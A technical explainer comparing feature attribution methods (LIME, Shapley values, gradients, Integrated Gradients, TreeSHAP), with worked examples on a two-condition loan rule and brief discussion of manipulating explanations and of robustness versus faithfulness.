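# Gradient-based explanations: why they need differentiable models, and which robust designs withstand manipulation

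## Feature attributions, and what each kind needs from the model

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It takes the model and an input, and scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a patient's age, contributed to the prediction. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels, called an attribution map. Developers use attributions to debug models, auditors use them to check what a model relies on, and scientists use them to generate hypotheses.

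Some attribution methods only need to run the model on many chosen inputs and record the outputs. Gradient methods use derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each feature changes. A neural network's derivatives take little compute to calculate, but not every model has useful ones. Even where derivatives exist, they can change sharply between two inputs that look identical to a person. Someone could exploit this to change an explanation without changing the prediction.

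A model is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^d\to\mathbb{R}$ from $d$ features to a score, which for a classifier is the score of one class. An attribution for the prediction $f(x)$ is a vector $\phi=(\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d)$. This definition does not determine the entries of $\phi$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that even requiring the entries to add up to the prediction gives only one equation for $d$ unknowns, so infinitely many vectors would satisfy it.

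The ambiguity appears even in a linear model. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) consider the capital that two investments yield after ten years, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. If someone puts 1,000 dollars into the first and 10 into the second, the first supplies 1,050 of the final 1,150 dollars, even though an extra dollar would yield 10 dollars in the second and only 1.05 in the first. So $(1.05,\,10)$ and $(1050,\,100)$ are both correct attributions. Ancona and colleagues call $(1.05,\,10)$ local, because it describes the effect of tiny changes around the input, and $(1050,\,100)$ global, because it measures effects against a baseline (here, investing nothing).

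### Scores from outputs alone

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model to the complicated one near a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first rewrite the input as a row of switches $z'$, each 1 or 0. For text, a switch keeps or deletes a word; for an image, it keeps a patch of similar pixels or paints it grey. LIME flips switches at random, converts each pattern back into a real input $z$, runs the model on it, and solves

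$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-w\cdot z'\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big).$$

LIME finds the linear rule that best reproduces the model's outputs, giving more weight to samples close to $x$. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The coefficients $w$ are the attribution, and a cap on the number of nonzero coefficients keeps it short enough to read. The switches limit what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no pattern of present and absent patches will explain the label.

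The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to split a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in $S$ are available. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the model's output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. The values for all features sum to the output with every feature minus the output with none.

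Exact computation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets, which is more than a million at 20 features. Most models also cannot run with features missing, so someone has to decide what "missing" means. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define $v(S)$ as the expected output given the features in $S$. They approximate it by filling in the missing features with values from other data, as if the features were independent. When features are correlated, this can produce inputs that never occur, and the scores differ from those under the original definition.

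KernelSHAP handles the cost. Lundberg and Lee proved that a LIME-style regression returns exactly the Shapley values if it includes an intercept, drops the complexity penalty, and weights each pattern of switches by

$$\pi(z')=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ counts the switches that are on. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running this regression on a sample of the patterns. With four features, a pattern with one or three switches on gets weight 1/4 and a pattern with two on gets 1/8. The all-on and all-off patterns get infinite weight, which forces the fit through those two outputs. LIME's own distance-based weights do not recover the Shapley values.

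### Scores from derivatives

The simplest gradient explanation is the gradient itself,

$$\phi_i=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the change in output per unit of change in feature $i$, for a very small change. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify it with a first-order Taylor expansion: near $x$, the model behaves like a linear function, and the gradient holds that function's coefficients. They draw the absolute values as a "saliency map". One backward pass through the network, the same computation that training uses, yields all $d$ derivatives at once.

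Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Gradient times input estimates how much of the output would disappear if the feature dropped to zero. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it this way, as a first-order approximation. For a linear model it is exact and gives $w_i x_i$, like the 1,050 dollars above. But multiplying by the input also gives every feature with the value 0 an attribution of 0. If black pixels have the value 0, a black ball on a white background never shows up in the map, however much the model relies on it.

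Both methods look at the slope in one place, and the slope can be zero even though the feature did all the work. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example built from a ReLU, the unit $\max(0,z)$ that many neural networks use:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the only feature gets no credit for raising the output to 1.

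Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, picks a baseline input $x'$ (a black image, say) and collects derivatives along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

Each feature's score is its average derivative along the path times its change from baseline to input. In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on half the path and 0 on the other half. The average slope is 1/2, so the score is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in output.

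That match is no accident. Integrated Gradients satisfies *completeness*: the scores sum to the change in output,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=f(x)-f(x').$$

To prove this, let $g(\alpha)=f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ be the output at each point of the path. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1)-g(0)=f(x)-f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

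Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. For $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ all the credit because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the entire path. The Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example and concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

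The scores depend just as much on the baseline. For $f=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives scores of $(1/2,\,1/2)$ from the baseline $(0,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$ from $(1,0)$. Researchers originally claimed that Integrated Gradients was the only method with certain desirable properties, but those claims had counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides new uniqueness results, each of which holds within a stated class of methods.

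SmoothGrad deals with noise. Raw gradient maps often look speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate at scales too small to mean anything. So they average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the vector of all $d$ derivatives, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. As the number of copies grows, this average approaches the exact gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at $x$ is the mean of $f$ over noisy copies of $x$. This holds only for signed gradients, which Smilkov and colleagues average. Sarpong and Commey define SmoothGrad with absolute values, and they note that this version is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

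### Three levels of access

| What the method uses | Methods | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on chosen inputs | LIME, KernelSHAP | any model that returns a score |
| Gradients with respect to the input | gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | any differentiable model |
| Internal layers | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM | neural networks with suitable layers |

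The methods in the bottom row need access to the network's internals. Grad-CAM reads activations and gradients at a chosen convolutional layer, so it needs a network that has one. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards from the output, unit by unit. Ancona and colleagues showed that common versions of both are equivalent to ordinary backpropagation with the slope at each nonlinear unit replaced by a ratio. DeepLIFT's ratio is the change in the unit's output from its baseline value, divided by the corresponding change in its input.

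That substitution loses a property of true gradients. They depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, so two networks that compute the same function get the same gradients, even if they are built differently. Sundararajan and colleagues call this implementation invariance and show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate it. The boundary between the levels is not perfectly sharp, because in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, one standard form of relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input.

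Attribution methods are often sorted into "model-agnostic" and "model-specific", but they are model-agnostic to different degrees, depending on the set of models on which their formulas make sense. Ribeiro and colleagues use "model-agnostic" strictly, for methods that treat the model as a black box. Integrated Gradients is not model-agnostic in this sense because it needs derivatives. The same few lines of code can still explain a logistic regression, a convolutional network or a transformer without knowledge of the architecture, though a decision tree provides no useful derivatives. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation of Captum, a widely used attribution library, lists methods that use only the model's outputs for "any traditional or neural network model" and Integrated Gradients for any model "that can be represented as a differentiable function". Grad-CAM also requires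 a convolutional layer.

Lacking access to a model's internals is also a different obstacle from the model lacking a gradient. A user who sees only the outputs of a smooth model can still approximate its gradient by changing one feature at a time by a small amount and dividing the change in output by the change in that feature. This takes $d+1$ runs of the model for $d$ features, which is slow but feasible. If a model has no informative gradient, even full access to it won't provide one.

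### What "differentiable" means

A function of one variable is differentiable at a point if its graph has a definite slope there. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ to show that smooth functions can flatten out too. The slope of $f$, $5e^{-5x}$, exists everywhere but falls from 5 at $x=0$ to about 0.03 at $x=1$. The second derivative, $-25e^{-5x}$, measures how fast the slope changes. A step of 0.01 lowers the slope by about 0.25 near 0, where the graph bends sharply, but by less than 0.002 near 1, where it is almost straight.

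The ReLU example, $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, consists of two straight pieces, so it is *piecewise linear*. Its slope is 1 to the left of $x=1$ and 0 to the right, and it has no slope at the kink. The function is therefore *differentiable almost everywhere*, meaning that the points where it has no derivative take up no length (or, with more features, no volume). ReLU networks have the same structure in many dimensions. They divide the input space into regions, and the gradient is constant inside each region but can jump at the borders.

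Integrated Gradients tolerates such kinks, but completeness also requires the function to be continuous. A step function is not continuous, and its slope is zero wherever it exists, so the integral misses the jump. Even a continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere in the input space may have no gradient along the path, because the path is only a line through that space. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the two features are equal along the entire path. No gradient exists anywhere on it, so the attribution depends on which slope the software assigns to a tie.

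With $d$ features, the second derivative becomes the *Hessian*, a $d\times d$ matrix $H$ with entries $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\,\partial x_j$. For a small step $\delta$,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)\approx\nabla f(x)+H\delta.$$

The Hessian measures curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. High curvature lets a tiny change to the input greatly change a gradient explanation. The Hessian can't capture this in a ReLU network, because it is zero inside each linear region and undefined at the borders between regions, where all the change in the gradient occurs.

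### Two kinds of manipulation

An attacker can change the input or the model. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, put both in one notation. In an input manipulation, the model stays as it is and the attacker replaces $x$ with a nearby $x'$ such that

$$f(x')\approx f(x)\quad\text{but}\quad \phi(f,x')\neq\phi(f,x).$$

In a model manipulation, the inputs stay as they are and the attacker replaces $f$ with a model $f'$ such that, on the real data,

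$$f'(x)\approx f(x)\quad\text{but}\quad \phi(f',x)\neq\phi(f,x).$$

The attackers are typically different people. Someone who submits a photograph or a loan application controls the input, while a company that wants a biased model to pass an audit controls the model. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that an attacker who manipulates inputs targets one prediction at a time, whereas one who manipulates the model usually seeks a single set of parameters that corrupts the explanations of many inputs at once. A defence against one kind of attack need not help against the other. For example, a proof that a model's explanations remain stable under small input changes does not protect against a company that swapped the model before the proof began.

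### Robustness and faithfulness

An explanation is robust if it changes little when the input changes little. One common measure is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the attribution within a distance $r$ of the input:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(f,y)-\phi(f,x)\|.$$

Faithfulness is a separate property: how well the explanation reflects what the deployed model computes. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced the measure above along with a companion for faithfulness, called infidelity. Subtract a random perturbation $I$ from the input, let the attribution predict the resulting drop in output, and average the squared error:

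$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I\cdot\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

Neither property concerns whether the map looks sensible. If a classifier recognises dogs by the grass behind them, a faithful map highlights the grass.

Robustness alone is trivial to achieve. A method that returns the same heatmap for every image and every model has a max-sensitivity of zero, and no manipulation of the input or the model can change its output. But that heatmap explains nothing about the model, so any claim that a method is robust needs to come with a faithfulness score.

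For a linear model, the gradient explanation is both faithful and robust. The gradient is the same vector $w$ everywhere, so its max-sensitivity is zero, and $I\cdot w$ predicts every drop in output exactly, so its infidelity is also zero. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) treats faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and low complexity as properties that no explanation can maximise simultaneously for any nonlinear function. If a model behaves differently at two neighbouring inputs, a faithful local explanation has to differ too, and that instability comes from the model. But the explanation method can also cause instability. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that explanations can change faster than the function they describe.

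According to Sarpong and Commey, averaging an attribution over a neighbourhood lowers its max-sensitivity and, under certain conditions, does not worsen its infidelity. They see the main tension as between fidelity to the model at the point $x$ and fidelity averaged over the points around it, rather than between sensitivity and infidelity. SmoothGrad favours averaged fidelity, because it gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model rather than of the model that made the prediction.

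## A two-condition rule explained by LIME, Shapley values and gradients

Even a model that fits on one line can receive several different attributions. Take a rule with two conditions:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1>0.5 \text{ and } x_2>0.5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A lender could use this rule to approve loans, with $x_1$ for income and $x_2$ for savings, both scaled from 0 to 1. The input to explain is $(0.8,\,0.7)$, where the output is 1. The reference is $(0,0)$, where the output is 0.

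### Outputs alone: half the credit each

To compute the Shapley values, we set every missing feature to its reference value. Then $f(0,0)$, $f(0.8,0)$ and $f(0,0.7)$ are all 0, and only $f(0.8,0.7)$ is 1. If $x_1$ is added first, the output stays at 0, and adding $x_2$ then raises it to 1. If $x_2$ is added first, the output rises only when $x_1$ is added. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders gives $(1/2,\,1/2)$.

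LIME, run on the four on/off combinations with equal weights and an intercept $b$, minimises

$$b^2+(b+w_1)^2+(b+w_2)^2+(1-b-w_1-w_2)^2.$$

The four combinations are balanced, so each coefficient is the mean output with that switch on minus the mean output with it off, which is $1/2-0=1/2$. LIME therefore also gives $(1/2,\,1/2)$, with intercept $b=-1/4$.

This agreement depends on the weights, the intercept and the number of features. If the weight halves with every switch that is off, similar to LIME's distance weights, the coefficients become $2/3$ each. With equal weights but no intercept, they become $1/3$ each. For a rule with three conditions, equal weights give $1/4$ per feature, whereas the Shapley value is $1/3$.

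### Gradients: no credit at all

Near $(0.8,\,0.7)$ the output is 1 in every direction, so the gradient is $(0,0)$.

Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of 0. Its straight path from the reference to the input consists of the points $(0.8\alpha,\,0.7\alpha)$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The output jumps from 0 to 1 at $\alpha=5/7\approx0.714$, where $x_2$ reaches 0.5, and is flat everywhere else, so both integrals are 0. These scores violate completeness, which requires them to sum to $f(0.8,0.7)-f(0,0)=1$.

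This does not contradict the completeness theorem, which Sundararajan and colleagues state only for continuous functions.

### Steep sigmoids: all the credit to one feature

An obvious repair is to replace each hard threshold with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve:

$$f_k(x_1,x_2)=s\big(k(x_1-0.5)\big)\,s\big(k(x_2-0.5)\big),\qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The larger $k$ is, the steeper the curve and the closer $f_k$ is to the original rule. Write $A(\alpha)=s(k(0.8\alpha-0.5))$ and $B(\alpha)=s(k(0.7\alpha-0.5))$ for the two factors along the path. By the product rule, Integrated Gradients splits the change in output into

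$$\mathrm{IG}_1=\int_0^1 A'(\alpha)\,B(\alpha)\,d\alpha,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_2=\int_0^1 A(\alpha)\,B'(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

As $k$ grows, $A'$ becomes a narrow spike of area 1 at $\alpha=0.625$, where $x_1$ crosses its threshold. At that point $x_2$ is only 0.4375, so $B=s(-0.0625k)$ tends to 0 and $\mathrm{IG}_1\to0$. The spike in $B'$ is at $\alpha\approx0.714$, where $x_1$ is about 0.571 and already above its threshold, so $A$ tends to 1 and $\mathrm{IG}_2\to1$.

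| Steepness $k$ | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Smoothing restores completeness, but the scores tend to $(0,1)$ rather than $(1/2,\,1/2)$. All the credit goes to $x_2$ because it crosses its threshold last. The plain gradient at the input is still almost zero after smoothing, with both partial derivatives below one millionth at $k=100$.

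The limit also depends on details that don't affect the rule's output. At the input $(0.7,\,0.8)$, the feature $x_1$ crosses last, and the scores tend to $(1,0)$. At $(0.8,\,0.8)$, both features cross together and get $1/2$ each. Moving the reference from $(0,0)$ to $(0,\,0.3)$ makes $x_2$ cross first, and all the credit switches to $x_1$, although savings of 0 and 0.3 both fail the condition. The Shapley values stay at $(1/2,\,1/2)$ in all these cases.

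The disagreement comes from the path, not from smoothing alone. At $k=100$ the four outputs behind the Shapley values are almost exactly 0, 0, 0 and 1, so smoothing barely changes those values. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) shows that Shapley values with a fixed reference are also path integrals of gradients, but along $d!$ paths that change one feature at a time. With two features, one path runs through $(0.8,\,0)$ and the other through $(0,\,0.7)$. The output jumps when $x_2$ changes on the first path and when $x_1$ changes on the second, so each feature gets $1/2$ on average.

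The straight path and the $d!$ paths agree for some models, including any sum of one-feature functions and products of two features. Where they disagree, Ward and colleagues prefer the straight path because it usually stays closer to the training data. The $d!$ paths can pass through points such as $(0.8,\,0)$, which may resemble no real case, and the model's output there may mean little. This objection is reasonable when high earners without savings are rare, but it doesn't apply to a rule whose output is correct everywhere.

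Another way of introducing derivatives does reproduce the Shapley values. If $x_1$ is included with probability $q_1$ and $x_2$ with probability $q_2$, independently, and excluded features take their reference values, the expected output is $q_1q_2$, which is smooth even though the rule is not. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) lists this construction, the multilinear extension, among the equivalent definitions of the Shapley value. Integrating its derivatives from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ along the line $q_1=q_2=q$ gives each feature $\int_0^1 q\,dq=1/2$. Every model has such an extension, because computing it requires only the model's outputs.

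So there is more than one way to make a model differentiable, and the choice can determine the attribution. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) likewise point out in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* that different sequences of smooth approximations to the same discontinuous function can lead to different attributions.

### Decision trees and the SHAP family

The two-condition rule is a small decision tree. It tests whether $x_1>0.5$, then whether $x_2>0.5$, and each route ends at a leaf with a fixed output. Larger trees also divide the input space into boxes with a constant output in each, so the gradient is zero inside every box and undefined at some of the borders. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees average or add up many trees, and a sum of piecewise constant functions is also piecewise constant. Their gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even though the output of a thousand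 trees may look smooth on a plot.

Merrill and colleagues' Generalized Integrated Gradients keeps the straight path but uses no derivative where the output jumps. It lists the thresholds that the path crosses and credits each jump to the feature whose threshold was crossed. If several features cross at the same point, it splits the jump among them with a Shapley calculation over the surrounding boxes. For the two-condition rule, the method gives $(0,1)$, as the steep sigmoids do. It needs the tree's thresholds, so a user with access only to outputs cannot run it as designed.

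TreeSHAP also reads the tree's structure, but it computes Shapley values. Its *interventional* version, which fills in missing features from reference inputs, works leaf by leaf. Suppose a mixture of input and reference values reaches a leaf only if a certain $a$ features come from the input and a certain $b$ features come from the reference. If the leaf's output is $c$, it contributes

$$+\,c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ to each of the } a \text{ features},\qquad -\,c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\ \text{ to each of the } b \text{ features}.$$

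These fractions are the shares of orderings in which adding that feature opens or closes the route to the leaf. In the two-condition rule, the only leaf with a nonzero output has $c=1$, $a=2$ and $b=0$, so each feature gets $1/2$. Summing over all leaves gives the exact Shapley values of a tree, and summing over all trees gives those of an ensemble. According to Chen and colleagues, computing time grows only linearly with the size of the model and the number of references, although the definition involves $2^d$ subsets.

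The original TreeSHAP paper, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), treats missing features differently. When a split uses a missing feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. Suppose half the training examples pass the test on $x_1$, and half of those pass the test on $x_2$. The expected output is then $1/4$ with no features known, $1/2$ with either one known and 1 with both. Each Shapley value becomes

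$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\big)+\big(1-\tfrac12\big)\Big]=\tfrac38.$$

The drop from $1/2$ to $3/8$ comes entirely from a different meaning of "missing". The calculation is exact in both cases.

TreeSHAP therefore works on trees without being model-agnostic. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) states that exact Shapley values are usually feasible only when a model has structure that an algorithm can exploit, and that users with black-box access turn to model-agnostic estimators such as KernelSHAP. Chen and colleagues compare 24 algorithms and classify KernelSHAP, but not TreeSHAP, as model-agnostic. Both can target the same quantity, so being model-agnostic is a property of the estimator, not of the Shapley value.

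Chen and colleagues used this shared target to test the sampling methods. They trained ensembles of 100 boosted trees on three datasets, computed exact values with TreeSHAP, and measured how quickly the model-agnostic estimators approached them. On the datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that samples each subset together with its complement converged fastest. On the dataset with 280 features, methods that take more samples for the features with variable effects did better.

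TreeSHAP is fast but less flexible than KernelSHAP. Lenders often convert a raw score into a rank among applicants, and that rank is no longer a sum over trees. Merrill and colleagues note that the conversion proposed for TreeSHAP in this situation assumes the features are statistically independent, which is almost never true of real data. KernelSHAP can use the rank directly as the model's output.

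GradientSHAP shares the SHAP name but needs gradients. According to Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, it adds Gaussian noise to the input, picks a random point between a baseline and the noisy input, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between input and baseline. The attribution is the average over many draws. It approximates SHAP values if the features are independent and the explanation model is linear between the input and the baselines. The two-condition rule is far from linear there, and its sampled gradients are all zero.

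| Method | What it uses | Scores for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, equal weights and an intercept | outputs | $(1/2,\,1/2)$ |
| KernelSHAP | outputs | $(1/2,\,1/2)$ |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | splits and leaf outputs | $(1/2,\,1/2)$ |
| Generalized Integrated Gradients | splits and leaf outputs | $(0,\,1)$ |
| Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP | gradients | $(0,\,0)$ |

With steep sigmoids and very little noise, GradientSHAP would approach $(0,1)$ like Integrated Gradients, but it could need many samples to get there. Steeper sigmoids match the original step more closely, but their gradients are harder to integrate. At $k=1000$, the factor for $x_2$ rises from 0.01 to 0.99 within about 1.3% of the path, so only one or two out of 100 random points would typically land there. Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for deep networks, and 50 evaluations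 on a regular grid could also miss this rise altogether.

### The case for gradients on smooth models

None of this counts against gradients where a model is smooth and its features vary continuously. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, argue that the plain gradient is then the right attribution. They define two kinds of faithfulness. A score is *qualitatively* faithful if its sign is right: for a positive score, a small increase in the feature raises the output and a small decrease lowers it. Scores are *quantitatively* faithful if they predict the size of small changes,

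$$f(x+h)=f(x)+h\cdot\phi+e(h),\qquad \frac{e(h)}{\|h\|}\to0\ \text{ as } h\to0.$$

The gradient meets both requirements for every differentiable classifier. A qualitatively faithful method can never give a feature a score with the opposite sign to the classifier's derivative with respect to that feature. The gradient is the only attribution that is quantitatively faithful.

These guarantees are local, and in general they have to be. Potyka and colleagues use the classifier $s(x^2)$, which might flag readings far from normal in either direction. Its output is 0.56 at $x=-0.5$, falls to 0.50 at 0 and rises to 0.73 at 1, so no single score at $-0.5$ can have the right sign for both the step to 0 and the step to 1. If a classifier is monotonic in every feature, so that raising a feature never reverses its effect, the sign of a nonzero gradient is right across the whole range.

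The uniqueness proof is short because the definition of quantitative faithfulness is almost word for word the definition of a derivative. The argument therefore depends on whether someone wants to know about small changes. At $(0.8,\,0.7)$, the two-condition rule has gradient $(0,0)$, which predicts the output without error as long as neither feature drops to 0.5. By this definition of faithfulness, $(0,0)$ is the only faithful answer at that input, and $(1/2,\,1/2)$ is wrong. An applicant can use the gradient to find out whether slightly lower savings would have mattered, but not why the loan was approved.

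Potyka and colleagues also tested the methods on logistic regression, where the weights show the direction and relative size of each feature's influence. They used three datasets, on banknotes, breast tumours and diabetes. For each method, they calculated the rank correlation between its scores and the weights, averaged over the test inputs. A value of 1 means both rank the features in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

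| Method | Banknotes | Breast tumours | Diabetes | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.01–0.02 ms |
| LIME | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.976 | 9–31 ms |
| KernelSHAP | −0.073 | 0.272 | 0.166 | 183–3,034 ms |

The gradient scores perfectly because, in logistic regression, each partial derivative is the feature's weight times a positive number that all features share. LIME scores almost as well but needs much more computation. Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP does not seem to capture the classifier's true behaviour at all.

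That conclusion goes too far. For a linear model with weights $\beta$, Chen and colleagues give the Shapley value as

$$\phi_i=\beta_i\,(x_i-\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average over the reference data. A patient with average glucose gets a glucose score of zero, however large the weight, and a patient below the average gets a score with the opposite sign. Logistic regression passes the linear sum through a sigmoid, so the formula is only a guide to its probabilities, but it shows why even exact Shapley values need not correlate with the weights. The experiment shows that SHAP is a poor way to recover weights. It does not show that SHAP fails at its own task of explaining how a prediction differs from the average.

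Potyka and colleagues had no agreed truth to test against for neural networks with five hidden layers, so they compared the other methods with the gradient. LIME's rank correlation with the gradient was between 0.84 and 0.94, and KernelSHAP's was between 0.26 and 0.30. They see LIME as the natural extension of the gradient to discrete features and models without derivatives. LIME can take the gradient's place for the two-condition rule, but its answer then depends on how far apart its samples are.

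### One framework, different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) explains the results of these comparisons by showing that eight popular methods all approximate the model $f$ with a linear function $g$ around the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they sample and in the loss they minimise. Some minimise the squared difference between the outputs of $f$ and $g$, while others minimise the squared difference between their gradients, which is called *gradient matching*.

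| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | input plus vanishingly small Gaussian noise | gradient matching |
| SmoothGrad | input plus Gaussian noise | gradient matching |
| C-LIME, a continuous LIME | input plus Gaussian noise | squared error |
| Integrated Gradients | input scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | input scaled by a factor just below 1 | gradient matching |
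| LIME | features switched off at random, exponential weights | squared error |
| KernelSHAP | features switched off at random, Shapley weights | squared error |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time | squared error |

SmoothGrad shows how the equivalence works. A linear function has the same gradient $w$ everywhere, and the $w$ that minimises the average of $\|\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)-w\|^2$ is the mean of the sampled gradients, which is what SmoothGrad computes.

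Han and colleagues justify gradient matching by integration. If $f$ and $g$ have the same gradient throughout a neighbourhood, they differ only by a constant. This argument fails when $f$ jumps. A constant function has the same gradient as the two-condition rule at almost every point, but it does not capture the difference between approval and rejection. Squared error reflects the jump if the samples fall on both sides of it.

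Their framework also yields a "no free lunch" theorem: unless the model is linear, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood fits badly in some other. To illustrate this, Han and colleagues trained a neural network to predict countries' life expectancy. For 100 test cases, they perturbed the features that each method ranked lowest, which should change the prediction little if the method is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

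On a linear model, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME recover the weights, while the other five methods recover each weight times its feature value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend additive-noise methods for continuous data and on/off methods for binary data. This partly supports Potyka and colleagues, whose logistic-regression test rewards exactly the methods that recover weights. It may also explain why LIME did so well in that test. Potyka and colleagues describe LIME as sampling points close to the input, which is more like C-LIME than the on/off version.

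### The smoothness that the axioms assume

The uniqueness theorems for Integrated Gradients exclude models with jumps, so they can't settle which attribution is right for the two-condition rule. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove theirs for two classes of model: real-analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point, and feed-forward networks built from analytic layers and ReLU layers, a class that also covers maximum, softmax and sigmoid units. Functions in both classes are continuous, so neither class contains the two-condition rule or any other decision tree with more than one output value. For networks with kinks, the partial derivatives must also exist at almost every point of the path.

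According to one of the theorems, Integrated Gradients is the only method with all five of these properties. It satisfies completeness. Its scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the individual models' scores. The scores do not depend on the features' units of measurement. If the output never falls along any path from reference to input on which each feature moves in only one direction, no feature gets a negative score. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, each feature's score is proportional to its value.

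The condition about negative scores closes a gap in earlier work. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) refutes a claim that a shorter list of axioms forces a method to average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. Its counterexample is a path that reverses direction and still satisfies every axiom on the list.

Kinks cause much less trouble than jumps. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace every ReLU in a network with softplus, a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as its bend sharpens. The Integrated Gradients of the smooth network then converge to those of the original, provided the path meets the kinks only at isolated points. This convergence fails for the two-condition rule, which has jumps. The scores for its smooth versions tend to $(0,1)$, while Integrated Gradients on the rule itself gives $(0,0)$.

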